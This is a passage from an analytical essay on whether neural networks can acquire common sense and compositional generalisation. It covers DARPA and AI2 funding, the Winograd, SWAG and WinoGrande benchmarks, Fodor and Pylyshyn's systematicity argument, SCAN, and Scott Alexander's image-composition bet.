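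The argument is a claim about what the data contain, and its weak point is the assumption that a fact nobody states is absent from the text. Hardly anyone writes that large things do not fit into small containers. But people often write about coats that would not go into a suitcase and sofas that got stuck in a doorway, and nearly everything they write agrees with the rule. A system that learns to predict text could pick up the rule from such examples, without labels. Only experiments can show whether there are enough of them. DARPA did not rely entirely on the argument, since one of its two strategies was to acquire common sense by reading the Web.

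### The Winograd schema

The best-known test of the argument was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed in 2010. He based it on an example from Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis of 1972. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. The standard example is:

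- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. People get both right without noticing that there was anything to work out. To justify their answers, they would have to explain that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside, so if it doesn't fit, either the object is too big or the container is too small.

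In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wanted an alternative to the Turing test that no system could pass by bluffing. An examiner shows the system one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun would give the same answer for both sentences in a pair and be right on only one, so over many pairs it would score about 50%. Any other cue in the words that the two sentences share fails in the same way.

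Levesque and colleagues also tried to ensure that the word that changes between the two versions of a question didn't give away the answer. They rejected a pair in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They concluded that a large collection of text would probably be little help, and called the test "Google-proof". In Winograd's example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer from the councillors to the demonstrators.

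Their reasoning is sound for the statistics they had in mind, mainly counts of how often words occur together. But a language model can assign a probability to a whole sentence, using all the words and their order. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) describes how two researchers, Trinh and Le, used this in 2018. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate, as in "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big", and compared the probabilities their networks gave. The networks had trained on large collections of text, and nobody had given them rules about containers. They got 63.8% of the original schemas right, and GPT-2 got 70.7% a year later.

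The results gave little sign of this when the designers ran the challenge as a contest in 2016. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that six systems entered a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions. Most relied on hand-built knowledge and did no better than chance. The best, a neural system, got 58%. If every question had two possible answers, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. According to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers gave no prizes and never held the second round. A funder looking at this evidence in early 2018 would have concluded that no machine had come close to passing the test.

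### Allen's $125 million

AI2 (2018) announced Paul Allen's $125 million commitment on 28 February 2018. The money was to fund the laboratory's existing projects and a new one, Project Alexandria, for three years. Alexandria would combine AI2's work on machine reading, language and vision into a single source of knowledge for future AI systems. Inside Philanthropy's *What's Behind Paul Allen's Big New Give for Artificial Intelligence?* reported that the commitment doubled AI2's budget. AI2 did not say how much of the money was for Alexandria, so the full amount overstates what Allen spent on common sense.

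Allen's stated reason was that AI "still lacks what most 10-year-olds possess". Oren Etzioni, AI2's chief executive, added that no AI system in use could reliably answer a broad range of simple questions, such as whether socks put in a drawer today will still be there tomorrow. Both claims were about AI as it stood in early 2018, and they were reasonable at the time.

The announcement also quotes Gary Marcus, who called common sense "the precondition for general intelligence" and said he was "hugely excited" about the project. The quotation shows that AI2 valued his public support, but not that he influenced Allen. According to Inside Philanthropy, Allen had been thinking about the nature of intelligence since childhood and had already put money into Cyc, the one earlier large effort to give machines common sense. Cyc began in the 1980s, and its builders entered everyday knowledge by hand.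 Allen's interest in the subject therefore probably had little to do with the arguments about deep learning.

### What DARPA asked for

On 7 September 2018 DARPA (2018) announced its AI Next campaign, worth more than $2 billion over several years. DARPA described a first wave of AI that used hand-written rules and a second that learned statistical patterns from data. It wanted a third wave of machines that could adapt to new situations. Its director, Steven Walker, said that training for current systems "must cover every eventuality", which he called "ultimately impossible".

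The $2 billion is a poor measure of how much DARPA cared about common sense. It covered both existing and new programmes, and commonsense reasoning was one item on a list that included faster security-clearance vetting and machine learning that uses less power. Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) reported that Machine Common Sense was one of the campaign's new programmes.

DARPA issued the call for its Machine Common Sense programme on 19 October 2018 and planned for the work to start in June 2019 and run for four years. The call described the absence of common sense as "perhaps the most significant barrier" between the narrow AI of the time and more general, human-like systems. It listed checking whether a machine's actions were reasonable among the uses of common sense, which is close to the argument that common sense would make AI safer. In March 2019 the agency's deputy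 director told a Senate subcommittee that the real breakthrough would have to wait until machines could "learn or otherwise acquire common sense" (Highnam, 2019, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). He also noted that research money around the world was going largely to machine learning. DARPA therefore had a reason to fund something else even if its officials thought machine learning had a fair chance of succeeding alone.

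The call is more even-handed than these statements. DARPA criticised logic-based systems as brittle, and said that systems that extracted knowledge from the Web understood too little of it. It credited "rapid progress in machine learning, especially deep learning" with helping to make the problem approachable. Teams working on the infant models could build in as much or as little as they liked, using any mix of symbolic, probabilistic and deep learning methods. DARPA thus claimed that machines lacked common sense at the time, but left open whether neural networks could acquire it. In the perceptron years the large sums had gone to the rival approach, whereas researchers who believed in neural networks could apply for this funding.

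Of the call's 38 references, 37 are to research on infants, minds and brains, or to the web pages of people who do it, and the other is to the SWAG paper. The call does not cite Marcus or the other public critics of deep learning. Officials may have read them anyway, but the acknowledged influence is developmental psychology.

DARPA drew most plainly on developmental psychology in the strategy it called Foundations of Human Common Sense. Teams would build models that learn from experience, as a child does, and have the abilities of an 18-month-old by the end of the programme. Psychologists had worked out what infants understand about objects, places and agents (beings that pursue goals), partly by showing them unexpected events and measuring their reactions. DARPA wanted to test the models in the same way. For example, a model might be shown a ball that rolls behind a screen and fails to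 come out, and would have to produce a measurable signal that this differed from its prediction. Harder tests would require it to learn about an unfamiliar object or solve a problem. By the fourth year, DARPA wanted the models to match infants on 80% of the milestones for prediction and 50% of those for problem solving.

The other strategy, Broad Common Knowledge, called for a system that learns "from reading the Web, like a research librarian" and knows what an average American adult knew in 2018. Teams would be free to use any technique, and would submit their systems every six months to five sets of questions from AI2:

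- what happens next in a described scene (this was SWAG)
- what happens next in a scene shown as an image
- which hypothesis best explains a set of observations
- how everyday objects and actions work
- how people behave socially, and what everyday events lead to

The targets were 50% correct on every set after the first year, then 60%, 70% and 80%. DARPA wrote that they represented "the expected pace of technology development" and were not "go/no-go" criteria, so a team would not lose its funding just for missing one. The targets are unusually good evidence of what a funder believed because they amount to a forecast with stated tests and dates.

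### The awards

Oregon State University received one of the awards, $8,741,152 over four years, for the infant strategy. According to AFCEA's *NAVWAR Pacific Asks Oregon State to Look into Artificial Intelligence*, a contract notice, the university would train its system in a simulator that reproduces an infant's view of the world, using data on how real infants behave. Oregon State University's *OSU receives nearly $9 million to make machines learn like toddlers* (2020) names a machine learning researcher, a roboticist and a behavioural psychologist as the project's leaders.

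AI2 also received money from the programme, which Sakaguchi and colleagues acknowledge in the WinoGrande paper. AI2's agreement number comes directly before that of a four-year DARPA award to the University of Southern California. AFCEA's notice of the California award does not name a programme, but it is very probably the same one. According to the notice, DARPA received 23 proposals and selected nine. If all nine awards had been as large as Oregon State's, they would have totalled about $79 million, or 4% of AI Next. That total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the awards probably varied in size. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), part of its budget request, attributes an increase for 2020 to "new start artificial intelligence programs". The timing fits, but the phrase is too general to tie any sum to common sense.

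DARPA (2022) announced interim results in June 2022 on robots that performed better after training only in simulation. This was progress in robotics, but it is still unclear how many of the infant milestones any team's models reached.

### A four-year target, passed before the start

When the call came out, AI2 had finished only one of the five question sets, SWAG. Its 113,000 questions come from captions of consecutive moments in videos. A system reads one caption and the opening words of the next, and chooses among four endings. In most questions, the right ending comes from the real caption and a small language model wrote the wrong ones. To keep out annotation artefacts, Zellers and colleagues used a procedure they called adversarial filtering. They trained several simple programs to recognise machine-written endings by their style, replaced the endings that these programs caught, and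 repeated this until the programs did little better than chance. People got 88% of a sample of the questions right. The best system Zellers and colleagues tried got 59.2%, where guessing gives 25%.

When DARPA set its targets for SWAG, a system had already passed the first-year target and was less than a point short of the second-year one. *BERT* (2018) appeared in the same month as the call. It introduced a Google network of the same name, with 340 million parameters in its larger version. Google pretrained the network on unlabelled text by hiding some words and training it to fill them in. After further training on SWAG's own questions, it scored 86.3%. DARPA had expected systems to reach 80% in mid-2023, and the programme was not due to start for another eight months.

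On the only one of the five test sets available, BERT had already reached a level that DARPA thought would take more than four years. It did not meet the fourth-year target as a whole, because the target applied to all five sets and AI2 was still developing the other four.

The Winograd schemas remained difficult for about a year longer. On one version of them, systems based on BERT did no better in 2018 than a program that always gives the most common answer. Kocijan and colleagues report that one system reached 72.5% on the standard set in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% in November. The second was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, which Sakaguchi and colleagues had trained on about 40,000 new questions in the same style.

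### Did the networks learn common sense or the tests?

| Test | Guessing | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 25% | 86.3% (BERT, 2018) | 88% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 47.3% (BERT, 2019) | 95.6% |
| Original Winograd schemas | 50% | 90.1% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 92–97% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 79.1% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 94% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 87.5% (GPT-4, 2023) | 94% |

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, explain the gap between BERT's results on SWAG and HellaSwag, which pose the same kind of question, by showing what BERT had learned from SWAG. When they removed the caption from each question, leaving only the four endings, BERT's accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still got 60.4%, more than the best earlier system had scored on the full questions. Nobody could work out what happens next from shuffled endings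 with no caption. BERT had mostly learned to tell human-written endings from machine-written ones, using differences too subtle for the simple programs in the original filter to detect. It therefore passed DARPA's target without showing the ability the target was supposed to measure.

HellaSwag is a version of SWAG with more convincing wrong endings, written by a stronger language model and filtered using BERT. Zellers and colleagues took the low scores as evidence that networks like BERT do not show robust commonsense reasoning by themselves. The controls on SWAG support this, but BERT's score of 47.3% adds less evidence than it seems to, because the researchers had selected wrong answers that fooled BERT. Stronger evidence comes from a network that was not used in the filtering, which scored 59% on SWAG but 33.3% on HellaSwag.

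Sakaguchi and colleagues did something similar with Winograd schemas. To build a dataset called WinoGrande, they paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands of schemas, then removed questions that a simple classifier could answer from RoBERTa's numerical summary of the text. RoBERTa got 79.1% on the remaining test questions. When the researchers trained and tested it on only the words around the gap, such as "because the ___ is too large", it got 50%, the same as guessing, whereas most of the score on SWAG had remained without the context. Word association near the gap therefore cannot explain RoBERTa's result on WinoGrande.

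In the paper, RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the whole collection, but only at chance after training on the 9,248 that had passed the filter. It therefore needed the questions that the filter removed to learn the task. Those questions may be good training examples because they are easier, or RoBERTa may have learned a shortcut from them that still works on some of the test questions.

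The original Winograd schemas also contain artefacts, but too few to explain the scores. Kocijan and colleagues cite a study that found 37 of the 273 sentences easy to solve by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which is easy because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. A system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest at random would score 57%. RoBERTa scored 90.1%, so it must have got at least 88% of the other 236 right.

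Subtler explanations remain. Elazar and colleagues, quoted by Kocijan and colleagues, blamed lax scoring, leftover artefacts, and knowledge that leaks into the test from large training sets. When the researchers corrected for these, the models did significantly worse. However, they studied systems specially trained on Winograd-style questions, so their analysis does not cover models that learn from unlabelled text alone.

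Later models needed much less special training. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study built on paraphrased WinoGrande sentences, lists GPT-4 at 87.5%. GPT-4 was given only a few example questions first, so it had much less chance than RoBERTa to learn the quirks of the set. Size also helped. Meta's LLaMA 2 scored 69.2% with 7 billion parameters and 80.2% with 70 billion. These scores could still be too high, because the answers are public and some of the questions may have been in the pretraining data. The models of 2026 are several generations beyond GPT-4 and presumably score higher. But all these tests are in words, so even a perfect score would not show that a network can predict that a ball will come out from behind a screen.

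### The designers' second thoughts

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had designed the Winograd challenge with Levesque, wrote the account of its defeat with Kocijan, Marcus and Thomas Lukasiewicz. They conceded that it was "a mistake to assume" that a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Large language models did this very well, "in contrast to our expectations and predictions". But the five researchers still saw little evidence that the models could do commonsense reasoning "consistently well".

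The concession settles the narrow claim, since systems trained on text did what the designers had thought wildly implausible. It is less clear that the broader doubt is fair. Levesque and colleagues had offered the challenge as a test that nobody could pass without thinking. If failing it was evidence that machines lacked common sense, passing it should be some evidence that they had acquired it, yet the five authors give that evidence very little weight.

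Others had expected this outcome from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Two months later another researcher, Ed Hovy, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

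The authors now doubt that any test made of many small questions of one kind can measure common sense. They suggest longer tasks with free-form answers, such as reading a document and discussing it, which they admit are hard to grade. Until researchers agree on how to grade them, the claim that networks lack common sense cannot be refuted, but it also gives funders little basis for deciding what to support.

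### What the money bought

Neither programme was responsible for the networks that overturned the forecast. BERT appeared before DARPA had made any Machine Common Sense awards, and it came from a company already investing heavily in language models. Money from Allen and DARPA did help pay for tests of such networks, although the dates limit how much can be attributed to either. SWAG came out two months before DARPA's call, with support from the National Science Foundation, two older intelligence and defence programmes, Google and Facebook. HellaSwag appeared in May 2019, a month before the programme's planned start. WinoGrande acknowledges support from Machine Common Sense, but its first version came out in July 2019, so the work had probably begun before the programme did. Researchers at AI2 worked on all three, so Allen's commitment probably paid for part of them.

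The tests cost little compared with the programmes. The SWAG dataset cost $23,000, not counting the researchers' time, and Oregon State's award alone could have paid for it 380 times. Believers in scale also used one of the tests to track their progress. The developers of LLaMA 2, Gemma 2 and GPT-4 all reported scores on WinoGrande, which DARPA had helped to fund because machines lacked common sense.

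Davis had collected 157 benchmarks for common sense by the time Kocijan and colleagues wrote. They still judged that common-sense research was a small and rapidly shrinking fraction of AI research, because the rest of the field had grown so much faster.

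## Compositionality, or combining known parts in new ways

Allen and DARPA worried about facts that machines had never learned. Other critics doubted that a network could fully use what it had learned. For example, it might have learned what ravens, keys and mouths look like and still be unable to draw a raven with a key in its mouth. Compositionality is the property that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they are combined. These critics expected a network trained on examples to handle familiar combinations but fail on new ones.

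The argument behind this doubt dates from 1988, and many people later read more about engineering into it than it contains. Researchers could test compositionality more cleanly than common sense, because they could invent small languages and control every example a network saw. In 2017, networks failed some of these tests almost completely. Scores later rose a great deal, usually after someone changed the training, the prompt or the network's design, so people could still argue about whether the missing ability came from the network or from the person who made the change.

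### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s some psychologists proposed neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that people don't know their language in the way a tourist knows a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and held that thoughts have it too. Condensed from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, their argument runs:

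1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A theory of the mind must explain why this is true of all minds. Merely allowing for it is not enough.
3. The only explanation is that mental representations have constituent structure. The two thoughts contain the same parts, with the same meanings, in different arrangements.
4. A network either has representations of this kind or lacks them.
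5. If it lacks them, it does not explain why thought is systematic.
6. If it has them, it merely implements a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement a program.

Neural networks therefore either fail as a theory of the mind or offer no alternative to the symbolic theory. *Systematicity redux*, a later defence of the argument, calls this a dilemma.

The problem is clearest in a network that gives each concept its own unit. The thought that John loves Mary switches on the units for John, loving and Mary, and so does the thought that Mary loves John. Adding units for roles, such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient, distinguishes these two thoughts but not longer ones. The same units are active whether John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, or John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. An engineer could add a unit for each complete role, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, but Fodor and Pylyshyn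 calculated that this would take roughly as many units as the language has sentences. Nothing would connect these units either, so a network could have one for John loving Mary but none for Mary loving John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can have structured representations, since an engineer can use one to build a symbolic computer. They were asking which theory explains human minds, not what networks can represent, so someone who only needs a single network that combines words correctly can ignore the demand in step 2. Many people associate the argument with a prediction that goes beyond it, the missing-part claim that a network trained on examples will not become systematic unless someone adds symbols.

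### Replies to each premise

Some philosophers think that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerate how systematic thought is (step 1). Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that the claim that thought is systematic, once carefully defined, is either trivial or false. Others pointed out that people break the rules of deduction more often than they would if their minds applied those rules mechanically. These objections somewhat weaken the broad version of the premise, which covers inference and also animals, where Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted they were making an empirical bet. The example of John and Mary is much harder to deny.

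The demand for an explanation that covers all minds (step 2) is as hard for symbolic systems to meet as it is for networks. A programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". The entry on connectionism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither architecture guarantees systematicity without further assumptions about how the system processes sentences. This is probably the most damaging reply, because it removes the symbolic theory's supposed advantage.

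Several authors have challenged the claim that constituent structure is the only explanation (step 3) by offering evolutionary ones. An animal that has to track objects whose properties keep changing is more likely to survive if it can think about any object having any property. That might explain why systematic minds exist, but not how they work, and they could still work through constituent structure.

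Step 4 is true by logic. The most discussed reply to the later steps came from Chalmers (1993), who objected in *Connectionism and compositionality* that if the reasoning about units showed that networks cannot represent structure, it would also show that the brain cannot, and nor can a network that implements a symbolic computer. Chalmers traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept stays tied to its own units. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for Mary can differ depending on whether she loves or is loved. The objection applies well to the pages in which Fodor and Pylyshyn examine particular networks, but less well to the version above, which makes an explicit exception for implementations. Chalmers considered a version like that and replied that it assumes the disputed claim that only symbolic constituents will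 do.

Chalmers and others also denied that a network with structured representations must be implementing a symbolic system (step 6). A written sentence literally contains its parts, whereas a distributed representation may allow them to be calculated without containing them as separate pieces. Chalmers reported experiments in which a network operated directly on such representations. The philosopher Murat Aydede replied that a system like this may still count as symbolic in a broad sense. The dispute then depends on how "symbol" is defined, as did the one between Marcus and Bengio almost thirty years later.

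### A toy language called SCAN

Philosophers had meanwhile tried to define success. Hadley proposed in 1994 that a network is strongly systematic only if it can handle "Mary loves John" when no training sentence had Mary as its subject. A stricter standard also required the network to get the meaning right, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one had convincingly met it more than twenty-five years after the 1988 paper.

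Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test of this kind for modern networks. Brenden Lake was a psychologist at New York University and Marco Baroni worked at Facebook's AI laboratory. Their language, SCAN, has 13 words and 20,910 commands, and each command translates into exactly one sequence of actions. For example:

- Command: jump opposite left and walk thrice
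- Actions: LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing the action three times. A learner that has worked out what each word means can follow any command in the language.

In each test, one recurrent network read the command word by word and another wrote out the actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs so that they would not attribute one design's faults to networks in general. The table shows the best average accuracy that any design reached.

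| What was new in the test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the exact command, with training and test commands split at random | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" inside longer commands, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Length: 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| "Jump" inside longer commands, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The result on the random split is impressive, since the network had seen only 4% of the commands, about 840, and got about 93% of the rest right. The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" suggests that what it learned about an action depended on where it had seen that action. A left turn also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen it in many positions, but it had seen the action JUMP only as the answer to the single word "jump".

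One can object that nothing in the training data showed that "jump" behaves like "walk". The examples fit two rules, as they did when Marcus trained his networks to copy only even numbers. People choose between the rules by assuming that a new verb works like the old ones. Lake and Baroni anticipated this objection and added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. Adding eight raised accuracy on the remaining commands to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The network therefore failed because it had seen too few of these examples, although a person would need none.

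The errors were also strange. One network that did well on "turn left" could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

The result of the length test is hard to interpret because the test mixes two difficulties, a longer answer and an unfamiliar combination. "Jump around left" takes eight actions, so "jump around left thrice" takes 24, and the training set has no commands of this form because its answers stop at 22 actions. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman et al., 2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain this form. Networks were also bad at judging when to stop. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the correct length of each answer, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

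Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks of the time lacked the ability to extract systematic rules from their training data. They thought this helped explain why networks need so many examples, and supported the idea with a small translation experiment. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network was tested on eight similar sentences, such as "you are daxy", and translated only one correctly. They hoped that networks could still acquire the ability, either by training on many related tasks to learn how to learn, or by being given extra structure such as a separate memory.

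Other researchers soon questioned SCAN. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that it does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), written with João Loula, Lake and Baroni criticised their own design and instead tested new combinations of words that the network already knew well. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation with the new test but did not change their conclusion.

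### Longer training and small changes of design

The first way researchers raised scores on the hard tests was to build part of the solution into the system. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that processes word order separately from word meaning and does much better on "jump" than other recurrent networks. Some later systems reached 100% on SCAN by adding symbolic components. Critics had asked for such hybrids, but they brought only limited gains on other tests, so they looked more like solutions to SCAN than to the general problem.

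In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) found that earlier researchers had often not trained ordinary transformers properly. Researchers usually stopped training when a network's score on familiar kinds of data stopped improving. On tests of compositionality, that score reaches nearly 100% early, while the score on new combinations is still climbing. On COGS, a test in which a network turns English sentences into logical formulas, running the original training program for longer raised accuracy from 35% to 65%.

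Researchers also changed how the network represents word order. A standard transformer labels each word with its absolute position, so a network trained on sequences of up to 22 actions has had no training on position 30. Labels that record the distance between words avoid this problem. In some versions, all the network's layers shared the same weights, so an operation learned in one layer was available in all the others.

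| Test | Earlier result | Csordás and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, new combinations | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG (operations on lists), new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50% | 85% |
| SCAN, trained on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| SCAN, trained on up to 22 actions | 0% | 20% |

The COGS result refutes the idea that 35% accuracy was a limit of the transformer, because nearly two-thirds of the gain came from training longer. The other changes do add inductive biases, but much milder ones than the critics had in mind. They contain no rules about the language, and weight-sharing is the same kind of help that convolution gives image networks.

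The last row is the best evidence left for the critics. Output length alone was no longer much of a problem, since the network scored perfectly once its training set included the "around left thrice" form. Without that form it scored 20%, about the share of test commands that don't contain it. It had probably learned to produce long answers but still could not produce an unfamiliar combination. Csordás and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and called for models that assume analogies between rules.

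### Splitting the command in the prompt

A year later, a large language model solved SCAN's length test without training on SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave the model two prompts. One contained eight examples of splitting a long command into short ones, and the other contained 14 examples of translating short commands into actions.

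*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives an example of the method. The model splits "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates the pieces in that order, adding each answer to the prompt, where it can help with the next piece.

The method reached 99.7%, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes intermediate steps but gets no examples of how to split the command. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) also reports both figures. SCAN had been public since 2017, so the model may have seen it during pretraining. But memory is unlikely to explain the result, because a model that remembered the answers should have scored far above 16% with chain-of-thought prompting.

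This is strong evidence against the claim that networks need thousands of examples to follow new combinations, because earlier systems had trained on more than 16,000 commands and this one was given only 22 examples in its prompts. It is weaker evidence that the network could have done this without human help. People had worked out that the command should be split, and eight of the examples showed the model how to split it, in a language whose grammar has only 20 rules.

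The model also wrote short Python expressions instead of the long action sequences, and a separate script expanded them. This kept the text within the model's input limit, but it meant the model didn't have to produce long outputs, which was much of what the length test was meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues thought a model could learn to do the expansion too, which is plausible. A critic could fairly describe the system as a network combined with a plan and a small symbolic program.

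### Training on combination itself

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, followed their own advice from six years earlier by training a standard network on a stream of small tasks, each of which required it to combine parts in a new way. Word meanings changed from task to task, so memorising them did not help. The network had to learn how to work out a new word from a few examples and then use it in combinations. ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, a summary from a Catalan research institution, gives the example of a network that has learned "twice" and, when given the new verb "to tiktok", can immediately interpret "to tiktok twice".

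Lake and Baroni compared seven models with people on the same task. Only their own model matched people in the two qualities they cared about, systematicity and flexibility. According to Devitt of New York University, their model did as well as the human participants, and sometimes better, while the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did worse than both. Baroni said that year that such language models had been improving.

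The result refutes the claim that a network needs symbolic parts to be systematic, at least for small artificial languages, though someone had to design training tasks that rewarded combination. Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They met the engineering version of it by showing that a network can be trained to be systematic. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why all human minds are systematic. The same network would not have been systematic with different training, so answering them would also require showing that every child gets something like this training while growing up, which is possible but a separate claim.

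### The bet on image generators

SCAN is a tidy laboratory problem. In June 2022 the question reached a wider public through DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that drew pictures from descriptions and often mixed up the parts. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected slightly better models to fix this soon. A reader called Vitor answered that the problem came from the lack of an internal model of the world and was as hard as AI itself. They bet $100. The terms and the outcome are in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, and the five prompts asked for:

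- a stained glass library scene in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a digital art picture of a desert that a child is crossing on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

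On 1 June 2025 the best available system would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was correct in every detail for at least three prompts. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements. Robots could replace people in the prompts, because some systems would not generate pictures of people.

These terms are much better than those of most public arguments about AI because they specify a test and a date. However, they favor the machine by requiring only one correct picture in ten attempts. If a system gets a picture right only three times in ten, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The bet therefore tested whether a system could sometimes combine the parts, whereas a person who understood the sentence would do it every time.

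Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. The workers clearly accepted only the cat. They split evenly on the llama because some thought the object near its tail was a globe. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander then withdrew his claim to have won.

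Alexander was not alone in expecting too much too soon. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90%. In January 2024 Surge tested the best systems again. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 satisfied two prompts but still had trouble with bells on tails, foxes in lipstick and keys in mouths. Alexander had predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that a system called DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise hardly different, would solve all of these problems.

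Google's Imagen 3 came closer in late 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave it four out of five, while Alexander gave similar pictures three because he saw no lipstick on the fox. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o satisfied all five prompts, each on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. He accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

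Vitor's forecast was therefore wrong. The bet does not show that size alone solved the problem, because its terms allowed any kind of system and the one bigger model Alexander had named in advance failed.

### Harder pictures in 2025 and 2026

Alexander began his account of the win by saying he had bet that AI would master image compositionality. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered anything. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident.

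Marcus then tried his own prompts on GPT-4o. One asked for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Alexander had also found that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in the raven's mouth.

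These examples are hand-picked, and nobody measured how often the system failed. They show that it was unreliable when a scene had many parts or when the parts contradicted what animals and bicycles normally look like, but not that its success on the bet came from memory. Marcus himself reported that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, a combination very unlikely to be in its training data. Alexander suggested that the system loses track of long prompts much as a person does after hearing one once, but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

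Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in large language models. An example from April 2026 suggests otherwise. Willison (2026) reposted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a police car chases a pelican on a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican, and a horse rides the astronaut. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as a test in 2022. It is a good test because a system that relies on what usually goes together will put the astronaut on top. It is also a version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, with a horse and an astronaut in place of John and Mary. We can infer little about how often the system succeeds from either this one picture or Marcus's failures.

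### What the belief did to research

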